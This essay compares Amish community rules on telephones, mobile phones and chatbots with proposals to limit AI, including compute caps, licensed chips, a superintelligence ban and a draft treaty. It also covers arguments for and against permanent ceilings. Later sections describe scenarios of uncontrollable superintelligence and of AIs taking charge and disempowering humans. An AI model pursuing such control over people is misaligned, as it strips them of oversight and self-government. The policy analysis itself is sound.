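The telephone shows this process over more than a century. From 1898 to 1912, promoters in Lancaster County developed fourteen telephone companies, and some farmers ran their own wires between fence posts. Umble describes party lines that linked four to six neighbours, and anyone on the line could listen in. In about 1910, some Amish women used one to talk about another woman, who had picked up her receiver and heard them. *Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, quotes an Amish man who said that the quarrel came before the church, and that the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them.

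Some members refused to give up their telephones. The church divided, and the Old Order Amish lost about a fifth of their members. The Old Order remember the telephone as a principal cause, but the breakaway group, which became known as the Beachy Amish, attributes the split more to its unwillingness to shun people who had left the church. Whatever the cause, the agreement of 1910 came about partly because dissenters left. According to the only account from inside the church, the leaders proposed the ban.

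The Old Order Mennonites in the same county decided differently. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones. But in 1907, after his oldest and most conservative deacon begged him to avoid a split, he let ordinary members keep their telephones and banned them only for clergy. Both communities are still there, so the survival of either one can't have depended on which of the two rules it chose.

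The Amish who disconnected could still call a doctor from the shared booths, but they had to walk there, and incoming calls didn't interrupt supper. Over the following decades, business owners moved their telephones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner will be beside an outdoor phone.

Mobile phones first reached the Amish in the early 1990s through builders working on new housing estates that had no telephone lines yet. One man told Nolt that mobile phones became "okay 2.0" because churches had already approved landlines in some circumstances. More business owners came to see them as essential after the 2009 recession, when competition for customers increased. Nolt thinks most Amish communities would probably have slowly accepted mobile phones if they had only made calls. But the phones gained text messages and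 cameras and then, especially after 2007, fast internet access. The Amish had already ruled out the internet because of its worldliness and its links with television and video games, and now people could carry it into the house in a pocket.

Supporters argued that the phones met the old conditions because people used them for business and away from home, and several workers could share one. Critics, some of whom also owned businesses, answered that these similarities were superficial. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his own mobile phone explained a deeper objection to a group of young people in Lancaster County. He began with pornography and "the immoral chatter of social media", but his main point was about privacy. He believed that people need others' help to make consistently good choices. A phone with internet access makes choices private, so the church doesn't know there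 is anything to discuss.

If he is right, the smartphone threatens the way the Amish decide which technologies to use as well as their morals, because a district can only run a trial on something its members can observe.

Some districts compromised on a box that picks up a wireless signal and connects it to an ordinary cordless telephone. Nolt visited congregations in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had accepted it. The box can run on a battery and travel to a building site, but it can't send texts, show video or reach the internet. Members who owned mobile phones gave them up. The others accepted that people might bring the new telephones into their houses more easily than a landline, though the telephones are too bulky to hide. Ems found a similar device in Indiana, in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. It sat in a plywood box and ran off a vehicle's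 cigarette lighter. The whole crew shared it and could hear every call.

The compromise hasn't ended the argument. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church had a rule against it. One of her closest contacts, a 57-year-old minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She doesn't regard this as cheating because, in her view, families and churches discuss these decisions at length and leave individuals some freedom to adapt, without writing every exception into the Ordnung. Hoover, less charitably, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Amish in Lancaster County had found loopholes for their smartphones, that the leadership was working on the problem, and that he was "pretty sure there is going to be a big split".

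Neither Ems nor Hoover offers numbers, and both may be right about different people. Ems drew partly on interviews with church leaders, who have some reason to describe rule-breaking as flexibility, and Hoover sells a rival product. Hoover's warning applies mainly to a man who hides a phone in the barn, and less to a minister who uses Facebook openly and asks others to hold him to account.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

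In May 2026, New York Magazine published Erik German's account of the Wengerds, an Old Order family in Holmes County who use AI. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, had ChatGPT help him write a Valentine's note, and his wife could tell because it was too eloquent. His congregation bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* adds that Amish users there mostly want help with emails, contracts and spreadsheets, and that they use it almost entirely at work. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication business, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John, who is 19, likes that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.

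Few Amish people do any of this. Marcus Yoder, a historian at a local heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. That is less than 5 percent of the settlement's roughly 40,000 people, or at most about 2,000. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, which discusses these figures, treats AI as a technology the Amish have not yet decided on. So far, some people are trying it out, which is how Amish decisions about technology usually begin.

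The blog Ethics Alarms (2026) called the Amish a "cult without integrity" about technology. The charge is unfair because the Amish haven't promised to reject new machines. They ought to worry more that a rule about a device can become outdated without anyone breaking it or buying anything new. Lewis Wengerd, who is 21 and belongs to a church that bans smartphones, wanted to research an excavating machine and had no computer at hand, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone and talked to the AI. The flip phone was acceptable partly because it seemed unable to do this sort of thing.

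Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026) doubts that people can keep judging inventions one at a time at the present speed. If a community considered hooks and eyes, then laces, then buttons, the industry would move on before the community had decided about the hooks. The essay suggests judging whole categories instead. The timing of Amish decisions partly supports this worry. The Amish banned home telephones about thirty years after telephone service reached Lancaster, whereas a district in 2026 had held only about seven reviews of its Ordnung since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

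The Amish make some decisions by category. Refusing to connect their homes to the public electricity supply spared them from ruling separately on the vacuum cleaner, the television and the games console. They can power the few things they want from other sources. AI is harder to exclude this way because it reaches people through telephone lines and internet connections that some churches have already approved. A district could forbid members to consult chatbots at all, but a member's neighbours couldn't tell a call to ChatGPT from any other phone call.

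### When members cannot agree

Districts hold services in members' houses and divide peacefully when they grow too large for them. They can also split over their rules, as in 1910. In the 1960s, reformers in Ohio and Pennsylvania left the Old Order and founded the New Order Amish. The Ohio reformers mainly wanted changes in faith and conduct. They opposed tobacco and alcohol, wanted stricter courtship, and favoured Sunday schools and missionary work. Amish America's *New Order Amish vs. Old Order* treats the 1966 division in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, as more concerned with technology.

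Anna Schrock, who grew up in the Lancaster group, remembers it differently. In *The New Order Amish in Lancaster County*, she explains that the founding parents wanted to study the Bible together and keep their children away from drink. They turned to technology only when they had to settle their own rules, and then allowed electricity and telephones at home, tractors in the fields and rubber tyres. Her account of the founding is secondhand, and people who leave a church may prefer to remember leaving for religious reasons rather than for technology. Still, her account fits the Ohio case and suggests that quarrels about technology are often part of larger quarrels about how to live.

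The Lancaster group had two good-sized churches, but both were gone by about 2012. Members kept leaving for the Beachy Amish, who held nearly the same beliefs and drove cars. The New Order didn't shun people who left, so members could switch with few consequences. Eventually only older people remained. They were finding it hard to host services at home, and they joined their families in the Beachy church.

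The Ohio churches are evidence against the conclusion an Old Order bishop might draw from this, that each relaxation leads to the next. They also allowed more conveniences than the Old Order, though not household electricity according to Schrock, and the New Order now has communities in quite a few other states. In Lancaster, the trouble may have been that too little still separated the New Order from a neighbouring church that allowed cars.

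Splits help to explain how the Amish can combine strict rules with equal votes. A member who loses an argument about tractors can, with some personal sacrifice, join or found a church that permits them, an option that citizens who lose a national vote usually lack. But each departure also removes a vote for change, which may be part of the reason an Ordnung looks stable.

### Dependence on the surrounding society

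A common objection is that the Amish can live this way only because other people don't. The Amish hire drivers who own cars, and they go to hospitals full of equipment that no Amish workshop could build. Verizon and AT&T supply the boxed wireless telephones. Hoover's plain computer runs on Linux, a free operating system that other programmers maintain. The military also protects the Old Order Amish, who forbid their members to join it.

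Defenders of the Amish have a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. The Amish never set out to be self-sufficient, and their rule about cars is meant to make a man depend on his driver. They pay for what they use and contribute in ways their beliefs permit. Elizabethtown College notes that some serve in volunteer fire companies and emergency medical units. Every small community also depends on a larger one, and people don't usually say that a village has lost control of its affairs because it buys its medicines from a factory abroad.

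Relying on military protection is harder to defend in this way, because the Amish can't pay for it with a clear conscience as they pay a driver. A defender could say that they didn't ask for protection and would accept the consequences of going without it. The Lancaster speaker in Amish America does list an expectation of suffering for their efforts among the things that guide Amish decisions. That position is consistent, but the Amish in modern America haven't faced an invasion, so it is unknown how many would hold to it during one.

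These answers don't show that everyone could live like the Amish. If nobody owned a car, there would be no driver to hire, and if every community waited to see how a new machine affected its neighbours, none would find out. Ems admires much of what she saw but warns against copying the Amish model wholesale, and mentions limited medicine and the pain of shunning among its drawbacks.

Unlike a limit on AI, Amish limits also work when outsiders ignore them. A family can keep television out of its home even if its neighbors watch it, but the Ordnung could not protect that family from an uncontrollable AI built by outsiders.

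## The case for humanity limiting its own AI

A ban on uncontrollable AI would have to bind everyone able to build it. Goertzel doubts that people could enforce such a ban without a guardian, but others think governments can agree on a worldwide limit and enforce it themselves. They want the limit in place before anyone builds a superintelligence, because afterwards people might no longer be the ones setting limits.

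### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for such a limit in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules). Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot or an engineered microbe that copies itself can spread out of control. He also expected the new technologies to let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

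He considered moving into space, but that would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. He also considered defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but thought such a shield could itself attack living things. He saw only one realistic choice left, which he called relinquishment: people would hold back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

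Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons take great effort to develop, but hostile states or terrorists can then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. The same reasoning fits AI quite well, since copying a trained AI costs almost nothing. But biological weapons had no paying customers, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, as Joy acknowledged. He also acknowledged that inspectors would have to look inside commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy. He left open which research should stop. Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, favoured a much narrower relinquishment.

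### Aguirre's limits on computing

More recent proposals mostly start with computers, which are easier to count than ideas. Anthony Aguirre points out that the only known way to make powerful general AI requires enormous computation on scarce chips. He notes in his chapter *How to not build AGI* that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them.

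Aguirre proposes two caps. The total computation behind anything an AI produces could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The speed cap is meant to stop an AI from operating too quickly for people to control, even if its training was legal. When he published the essay in March 2025, nobody had trained a system above the first cap. Companies would have to report their computing starting at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

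A cap of this kind needs rules for counting computation, which Aguirre gives in an appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*. If a small model learns from the answers of a large one, the large model's training counts towards the small model's total. Otherwise a company could hide most of the small model's computation in the large model's training. Discarded trial models don't count, however, so a company could use many times the capped amount of computation on experiments and still comply.

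The chips would help with enforcement. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key that let a regulator identify it and, by timing its reply, estimate its location. A regulator could also license a chip to do a certain amount of work, after which it would stop until someone renewed the licence. The Amish plain computer also restricts its owner by design, but its seller can't switch it off remotely.

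Aguirre proposes that the United States first pause training above the cap, though it might lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An international agency would later oversee the limits and could lower or raise them.

Below the caps, the rules depend on how independently an AI acts, how wide a range of tasks it can do, and how well it does them. An AI that is weak in all three would need no permission. A self-driving car is strong only in independence, and its makers might have to show that it is safe before selling it. An AI strong in two would need registration before training and independent audits before release. The developer of an AI strong in all three, which is how Aguirre defines AGI, would need approval in advance and would have to guarantee, among other things, that people could always switch it off.

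Aguirre's rules would allow AGI if somebody could prove it controllable. He expects few companies to try, because developers would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. In practice, he proposes a ceiling on superintelligence and a very demanding safety standard for AGI.

*Engineering the future* argues that people would lose surprisingly little, because biologists and doctors with good AI tools could do much of what people hope AGI will do. It admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and that almost everyone will still benefit. This is little comfort to someone dying of cancer now. Its better argument is that a cure would be of little use to her if the race to build AGI led to a world war, though the weight of this argument depends on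 how likely such a disaster is.

### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, released a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon.

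The signatories disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that an earlier statement requested in 2023. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the condition about scientific consensus, but not the one about public support. The public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, and the ban would then continue by public choice. Since the ban has no end date, it is a ceiling rather than a pause.

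The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how much public support would count as strong. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, reports an American poll that the institute released alongside the statement. In the poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because someone can dislike the status quo without wanting a ban, and the 95 percent may include people with no opinion. The 64 percent is better evidence of support for the ban, though it comes from one country and from an organisation campaigning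 for the policy.

### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty showing what a ban might look like. They published the full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. A shorter version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues followed in 2026 under the same title. The researchers want the halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades.

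Their cap on training is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's:

| | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Counts towards the same total | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Oversight of training | Registration from 10²⁵ FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP |
| Cap on running speed | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None |
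| Closer checks on groups of connected chips | From about 1,000 H100s | Above 16 H100s |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, so training it again would break the treaty. People could keep using it and the other 50 to 100 models that were already over the limit in mid-2025. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval on site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

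The drafters set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which left some margin below the level they expected to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. They would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it.

Governments would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone using them in secret would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the main ban. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think finding groups of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

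Like Joy, they would also limit research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. The ban would cover work on better training methods for general AI and on anything that would undermine the inspections. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This monitoring would be far more intrusive for those researchers than anything in Aguirre's plan.

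### Why a fixed limit rises

The proposal would limit research because a cap on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve, unless somebody keeps lowering it. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to train an AI of a given ability. The same cap then permits three times as much effective training after one year, nine times as much after two, and 243 times as much (3⁵) after five. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the five-year figure would be 7,776 (6⁵).

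The real rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold gain each year, from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Keep the Future Human* cites 2.5 for image recognition, which would give only about 98 times as much effective training after five years. Other measures suggest faster progress. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical challenge has been halving in size every three months, or shrinking sixteenfold in a year. But this measures model size rather than the computation used in training, and a small model can take a lot of computation to train.

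Progress can also jump well above its average rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery under a treaty could make the cap far too high before inspectors noticed. But a ban might slow progress, because researchers often find better methods by running large experiments.

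If the rate stayed at three times a year, the treaty's cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years to stay as strict. When the treaty began, anyone could train at that lower level without telling the authorities. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict tens of thousands of researchers than monitor everyone who owns a computer.

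Aguirre recognises the problem too, and expects compute caps to become harder to maintain and perhaps irrelevant. He hopes they will buy time. His plan has no general ban on research into better algorithms, so it relies more on the agency's willingness to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that have invested in staying just below it.

### Limits as a part of freedom

Most of these proposals treat a ceiling as a sacrifice people make for safety. O'Neill and colleagues argue that some limits would be good for people even if AI posed no danger. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, whose members think wealthy countries should stop pursuing economic growth as a goal and try to give everyone enough within the planet's environmental limits. The "economic alignment problem" in their title is that companies competing for profit and growth are unlikely to build AI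 that serves human wellbeing, whatever engineers achieve in the laboratory.

The paper borrows the social critic Ivan Illich's distinction between industrial tools, which make people dependent, and "convivial" tools, which increase their autonomy and leave them in control. It counts AI as convivial when people use it to solve particular problems, but not when it acts on its own and makes decisions for them. On this view, a doctor can use an AI to examine a scan without losing her independence, but she loses some of it if she has to follow the AI's treatment plan. Aguirre draws roughly the same line between tools and AGI, for a different reason. Illich's reason is also almost the opposite of that of the Amish, who limit technology partly to keep people dependent on one another.

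The paper's strongest claim about freedom is that "true freedom requires consciously setting limits on our desires" instead of letting technology determine them. This claim comes from post-growth thought in general rather than from Illich. Brains that evolved in scarcity may cope badly with abundance, so communities should decide by democratic discussion how much is enough.

The argument moves too quickly from one person's self-control to a collective rule. A man who puts his phone in a drawer at dinner limits his own desires, but if his town bans phones at dinner after he voted against it, other people limit his desires for him. The town may be right, and he may even be happier, but the ban doesn't make him freer in the paper's sense. The argument is strongest for people who already want the limit and find it hard to keep alone, like the Amish businessman who wanted his church's help in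 making good choices.

The paper also suggests "compute budgets" and caps on data centres' energy use. These might reduce environmental damage without preventing superintelligence, because a company could use its whole budget on one enormous model.

### Slowing down and stopping

Someone can want AI companies to slow down without wanting a ceiling. The head of an AI company might support slower progress or more outside testing, but still refuse to keep development halted for fifty years if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe.

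Political support for a ceiling is weak. In the 2026 version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues write that there is "not yet political will" to adopt it. They judged in mid-2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They therefore suggest starting with measures that build trust and make AI projects more transparent before working up to the full treaty. A government could accept all the early measures because it wanted safer or slower progress, so its cooperation would not show that it had accepted a ceiling.

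Leaders of AI companies have acknowledged the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as estimating a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Both remarks are compatible with wanting a ban that applied to everybody, though neither endorses one. Scher and colleagues think the companies might all be better off if everyone stopped, but that a company that stopped alone would mostly help its rivals. They estimate that an American halt would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt in both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

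### Who would be choosing

A worldwide ban would have to bind people who oppose it. The treaty would forbid anyone anywhere from building a superintelligence even once, so a dissenter could not escape the ban by moving to another country, the way an unhappy Amish man can move to another church.

How far people had chosen the ban would depend on where they lived. An American who opposed it could vote for candidates who promised to withdraw. A Chinese citizen would have no comparable way to replace the government that had agreed to it. A Kenyan might have even less say, because under the draft agreement only the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, would sit on the council at first, and each could veto any change. Other governments could join the treaty and sometimes take part in the council's discussions, and the council might later admit more members. But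 a government that stayed out would face restrictions on buying chips, and one that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and possibly stronger measures. The ban would therefore be an imposed ceiling for most Kenyans, who could neither control nor replace the governments enforcing it.

Supporters can reply that the alternative is no more democratic. The companies trying to build superintelligence haven't asked Kenyans either, and a mistake could kill them. Preventing someone from risking other people's lives in this way is more like stopping a man from testing explosives in a block of flats than telling him how to live. This is a good reason to think a ban could be justified, but it doesn't mean everyone chose the ban.

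Aguirre proposes that governments set the limit, but that the decision to go beyond it should belong to "humanity as a whole". There is a good reason for treating the two decisions differently, because people can lift a mistaken ban but may not be able to undo a superintelligence. That reason is weaker if the procedure for lifting the ban doesn't work. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could block an increase in the training cap, even if nearly everyone else wanted one.

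A treaty of this kind would still leave people more control than a guardian would. Human governments would enforce it, and they disagree with each other, need their citizens' cooperation and sometimes lose power. Kenya could bargain with them, or join other countries in demanding a seat on the council, whereas the inhabitants of KH's galaxy would have no way to pressure their enforcer.

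## The case against any lasting ceiling

Some people object to any lasting ceiling, whether a guardian or a council of governments enforces it. They do so for at least four separate reasons, which lead to different practical conclusions. Someone who fears permanent stagnation can accept a pause of a century, while someone who thinks that bans drive research underground may object to a pause of six months. It also matters whether the ban is a narrow one on a single kind of device, such as a machine that copies itself in the wild, or a broad one on a whole field, such as nanotechnology.

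### Problems nobody foresaw

The physicist David Deutsch, author of *The Beginning of Infinity*, thinks people can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve, if they find the right knowledge. But every solution brings new problems, and nobody can tell in advance what knowledge those will require. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch imagines asking someone in 1900 how to produce all the electricity people would want in 2000. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody would have suggested studying uranium. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch believes such a machine would eventually get stuck on a problem whose solution lies outside the limits its builders set.

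Deutsch argues against people who want an AI to be both creative and obedient, and he makes a similar argument about societies. His "static society" is engaged in a "relentless struggle to prevent knowledge from growing", according to a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*. In an interview with Der Spiegel, he describes a traditional society that sacrifices its best food to the gods and kills anyone who suggests feeding hungry children instead, so the idea can't spread. Such societies do change, but too slowly for the people enforcing tradition to notice. Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* gives Sparta as his example of a closed society and Athens as an open one. He credits modern progress to "traditions of criticism", settled habits of challenging accepted ideas, which he thinks have lasted only since the European Enlightenment.

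Eventually a static society meets a problem that its customs can't solve. Deutsch's example is Easter Island. As Dargo (2021) summarises it in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, the islanders were in trouble but kept carving statues until their society died. Archaeologists dispute whether the society collapsed this way, so the example is weak, but Deutsch's reasoning doesn't depend on it.

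The uranium example is also a weaker argument against a narrow ban than it may appear. Nuclear power supplied only about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000. A society that had banned uranium in 1900 would have burned more coal or built more dams. It would have lost something useful, but it could have kept developing. Most problems have several possible solutions, and a narrow ban rules out few of them, while a broad ban rules out many, including some that nobody has thought of. A ban on research also stops people from finding out what they are missing.

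A ban on superintelligence covers only one kind of machine, but that machine might help with every other problem. Deutsch's own theory implies that the loss would be smaller than this suggests. In Harris (2016), *Surviving the Cosmos*, he says that AIs could differ from people only in their knowledge, speed and memory. If so, people could in principle work out anything that an AI could, and the ban would only delay them. The delay might still be fatal if an asteroid or a new plague arrived first, so his argument also counts somewhat against temporary ceilings.

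Defenders of a ceiling can answer that people learn from mistakes only if they survive them. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Some might be almost impossible to defend against. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be to suppress the science leading to it. Nielsen finds that example implausible, but takes more seriously the possibility of tiny self-copying machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. Deutsch concedes to Harris that a single misuse of knowledge might end the human project.

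Caution about new ideas can also be reasonable when people have no safe way to test them. Kevin Jon Fernlund, whom the P2P Foundation quotes, says that societies before science were in this position. People may be in a similar position with superintelligence if building one is the only conclusive way to find out whether they can control it.

This defence works better for a temporary ceiling than for a permanent one. Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends partly on which technologies people develop first. Long-range missiles are less dangerous to a country that already has an effective missile shield. A ban could therefore last until the defences were ready, but people would have to keep learning before they could build them.

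### Stagnation as a catastrophe

Deutsch worries that a society under a ceiling will fail to solve some problem and collapse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to object even if the society never collapses. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential catastrophe as one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. This includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. If progress leveled off far below that point, Bostrom would call it a catastrophe even if everyone were healthy and contented for millions of years, because the future could have been so much better.

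On this view, a narrow ban is harmless if people can reach maturity without the forbidden technology. Nobody needs to engineer a deadly plague to cure diseases or settle other planets. A permanent ban on AI more capable than people is harder to judge, because nobody knows how far people could get without such AI. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which blocks progress forever, would clearly cause a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. KH's galaxy might avoid one if its inhabitants slowly became much more intelligent.

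Bostrom's argument gives little reason to oppose temporary ceilings and can even support very long ones. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A 1,000-year ban would take up a millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing everything by more than one in a million. But if there were a 2 percent chance that nobody would ever lift the ban, it would have to reduce the other risks by more than 2 percentage points. This calculation assumes that permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, which many people would dispute. Someone who cares mainly about whether people live good lives may not see millions of contented generations as a catastrophe.

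Defenders of a ban who accept Bostrom's values can reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably destroy humanity's potential permanently, while people can later lift a ban that they enforce themselves. This is a good defence of a treaty with a workable revision rule, but not of a guardian that would never let anyone lift the ban.

Bostrom has also argued for strong controls on technology. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that devastates the civilisation that invents it. To prevent this, he argues for more powerful government, with global reach and surveillance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that such a government would probably raise existential risk overall, even if the urn does contain a black ball. A world government that became a tyranny could itself cause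 permanent stagnation, and its surveillance would make it harder to overthrow.

### What it takes to enforce a broad ban

Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his call for people to give up certain kinds of dangerous knowledge. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says they disagree about "granularity", meaning how finely people should separate what they give up from what they keep.

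Kurzweil considers broad bans unworkable because dangerous and useful work are so closely connected. Nanotechnology comes from a trend towards smaller parts throughout technology, and people work on it in many projects with different goals, so no government could end it by closing one programme. Medicine likewise depends on chemistry, physics and computer science. Kurzweil quotes Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who concluded that people should give up modern technology altogether. Kurzweil agrees that its benefits and risks are entangled, but thinks the benefits are much greater. If responsible researchers abandoned a whole field, he expects that others would continue underground, and that terrorists might become the only people with deadly expertise.

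Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* argues that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in all these fields. Max More's reply to Bill Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, likewise calls voluntary relinquishment a fantasy and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia". These objections are connected because a government would have to watch everyone to be sure of finding hidden laboratories, and that much surveillance would bring it close to totalitarian rule.

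Kurzweil accepts some narrow bans. He supports a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that engineers should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also mentions a ban on machines that carry their own instructions for self-copying. In a design by Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil would still want regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so even his narrow bans would take away some of people's privacy. In a letter to Wired, he said such bans would not solve the problem by themselves but would give people more time to develop defences.

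He has some confidence in those defences because of the record with computer viruses. In 2000 he estimated that the harm from viruses was far less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He admits that viruses don't usually kill anyone, but argues that people would respond much more vigorously to something that did. This is plausible for a danger that grows slowly, but much less so if the first outbreak could kill most of the people who would have to respond.

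Kurzweil also objects to temporary ceilings. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), Kurzweil says he didn't sign because the criterion was too vague and those who paused might fall far behind those who refused. A short pause gives a secret project less time to get ahead, but a rival can ignore it as easily as a permanent ban.

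Kurzweil thinks that underground work would continue unimpeded under a ban. Defenders of a ceiling can answer this better for AI than for nanotechnology, because a secret AI project would have trouble getting enough chips, investors and experienced staff. Even a ban that some projects evaded could therefore gain the time he wants for developing defences. His objection becomes stronger as algorithms improve and secret projects need fewer chips. People might then have to let the ban lapse or hand its enforcement to a guardian. A guardian could probably find the hidden laboratories, but only with the sort of control that More feared.

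### Comfort without room to grow

Vladimir Nesov, who doubted that Goertzel's Nanny would be any easier to build than Friendly AI, has a complaint that would apply even if a superintelligence treated everyone very well. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that if AI development continues on its current path, AIs will probably end up in charge and leave people with a tiny share of the universe's resources. The AIs might care about people only slightly, but keeping people alive would take few resources. He compares this to people discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't let die out if they could save it easily and safely. One commenter thought this outcome fragile, because people would die out if the AIs cared a little less and would get a real share of power if the AIs cared a little more.

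Nesov objects to people getting only a tiny share of the resources, though he thinks even that could support an excellent life with a superintelligence looking after them. Thinking requires matter and energy, and a given amount of matter can do only so much computation. Someone who wanted to grow, over a very long time, into a mind as capable as the AIs in charge could never do so, because the AIs would keep nearly all the resources. In the remote future, when resources were running out, a small share would also mean shorter lives or smaller civilisations. He estimates that people could reach about 4 billion galaxies, which is roughly one for every two people now alive and about a twentieth of KH's figure.

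Nesov doesn't object to rule by a superintelligence as such, and expects it in any future where humanity survives. He compares it to physics, which governs everything people do without dictating their decisions. A republican would answer that a superintelligence, unlike physics, could decide to treat someone differently tomorrow.

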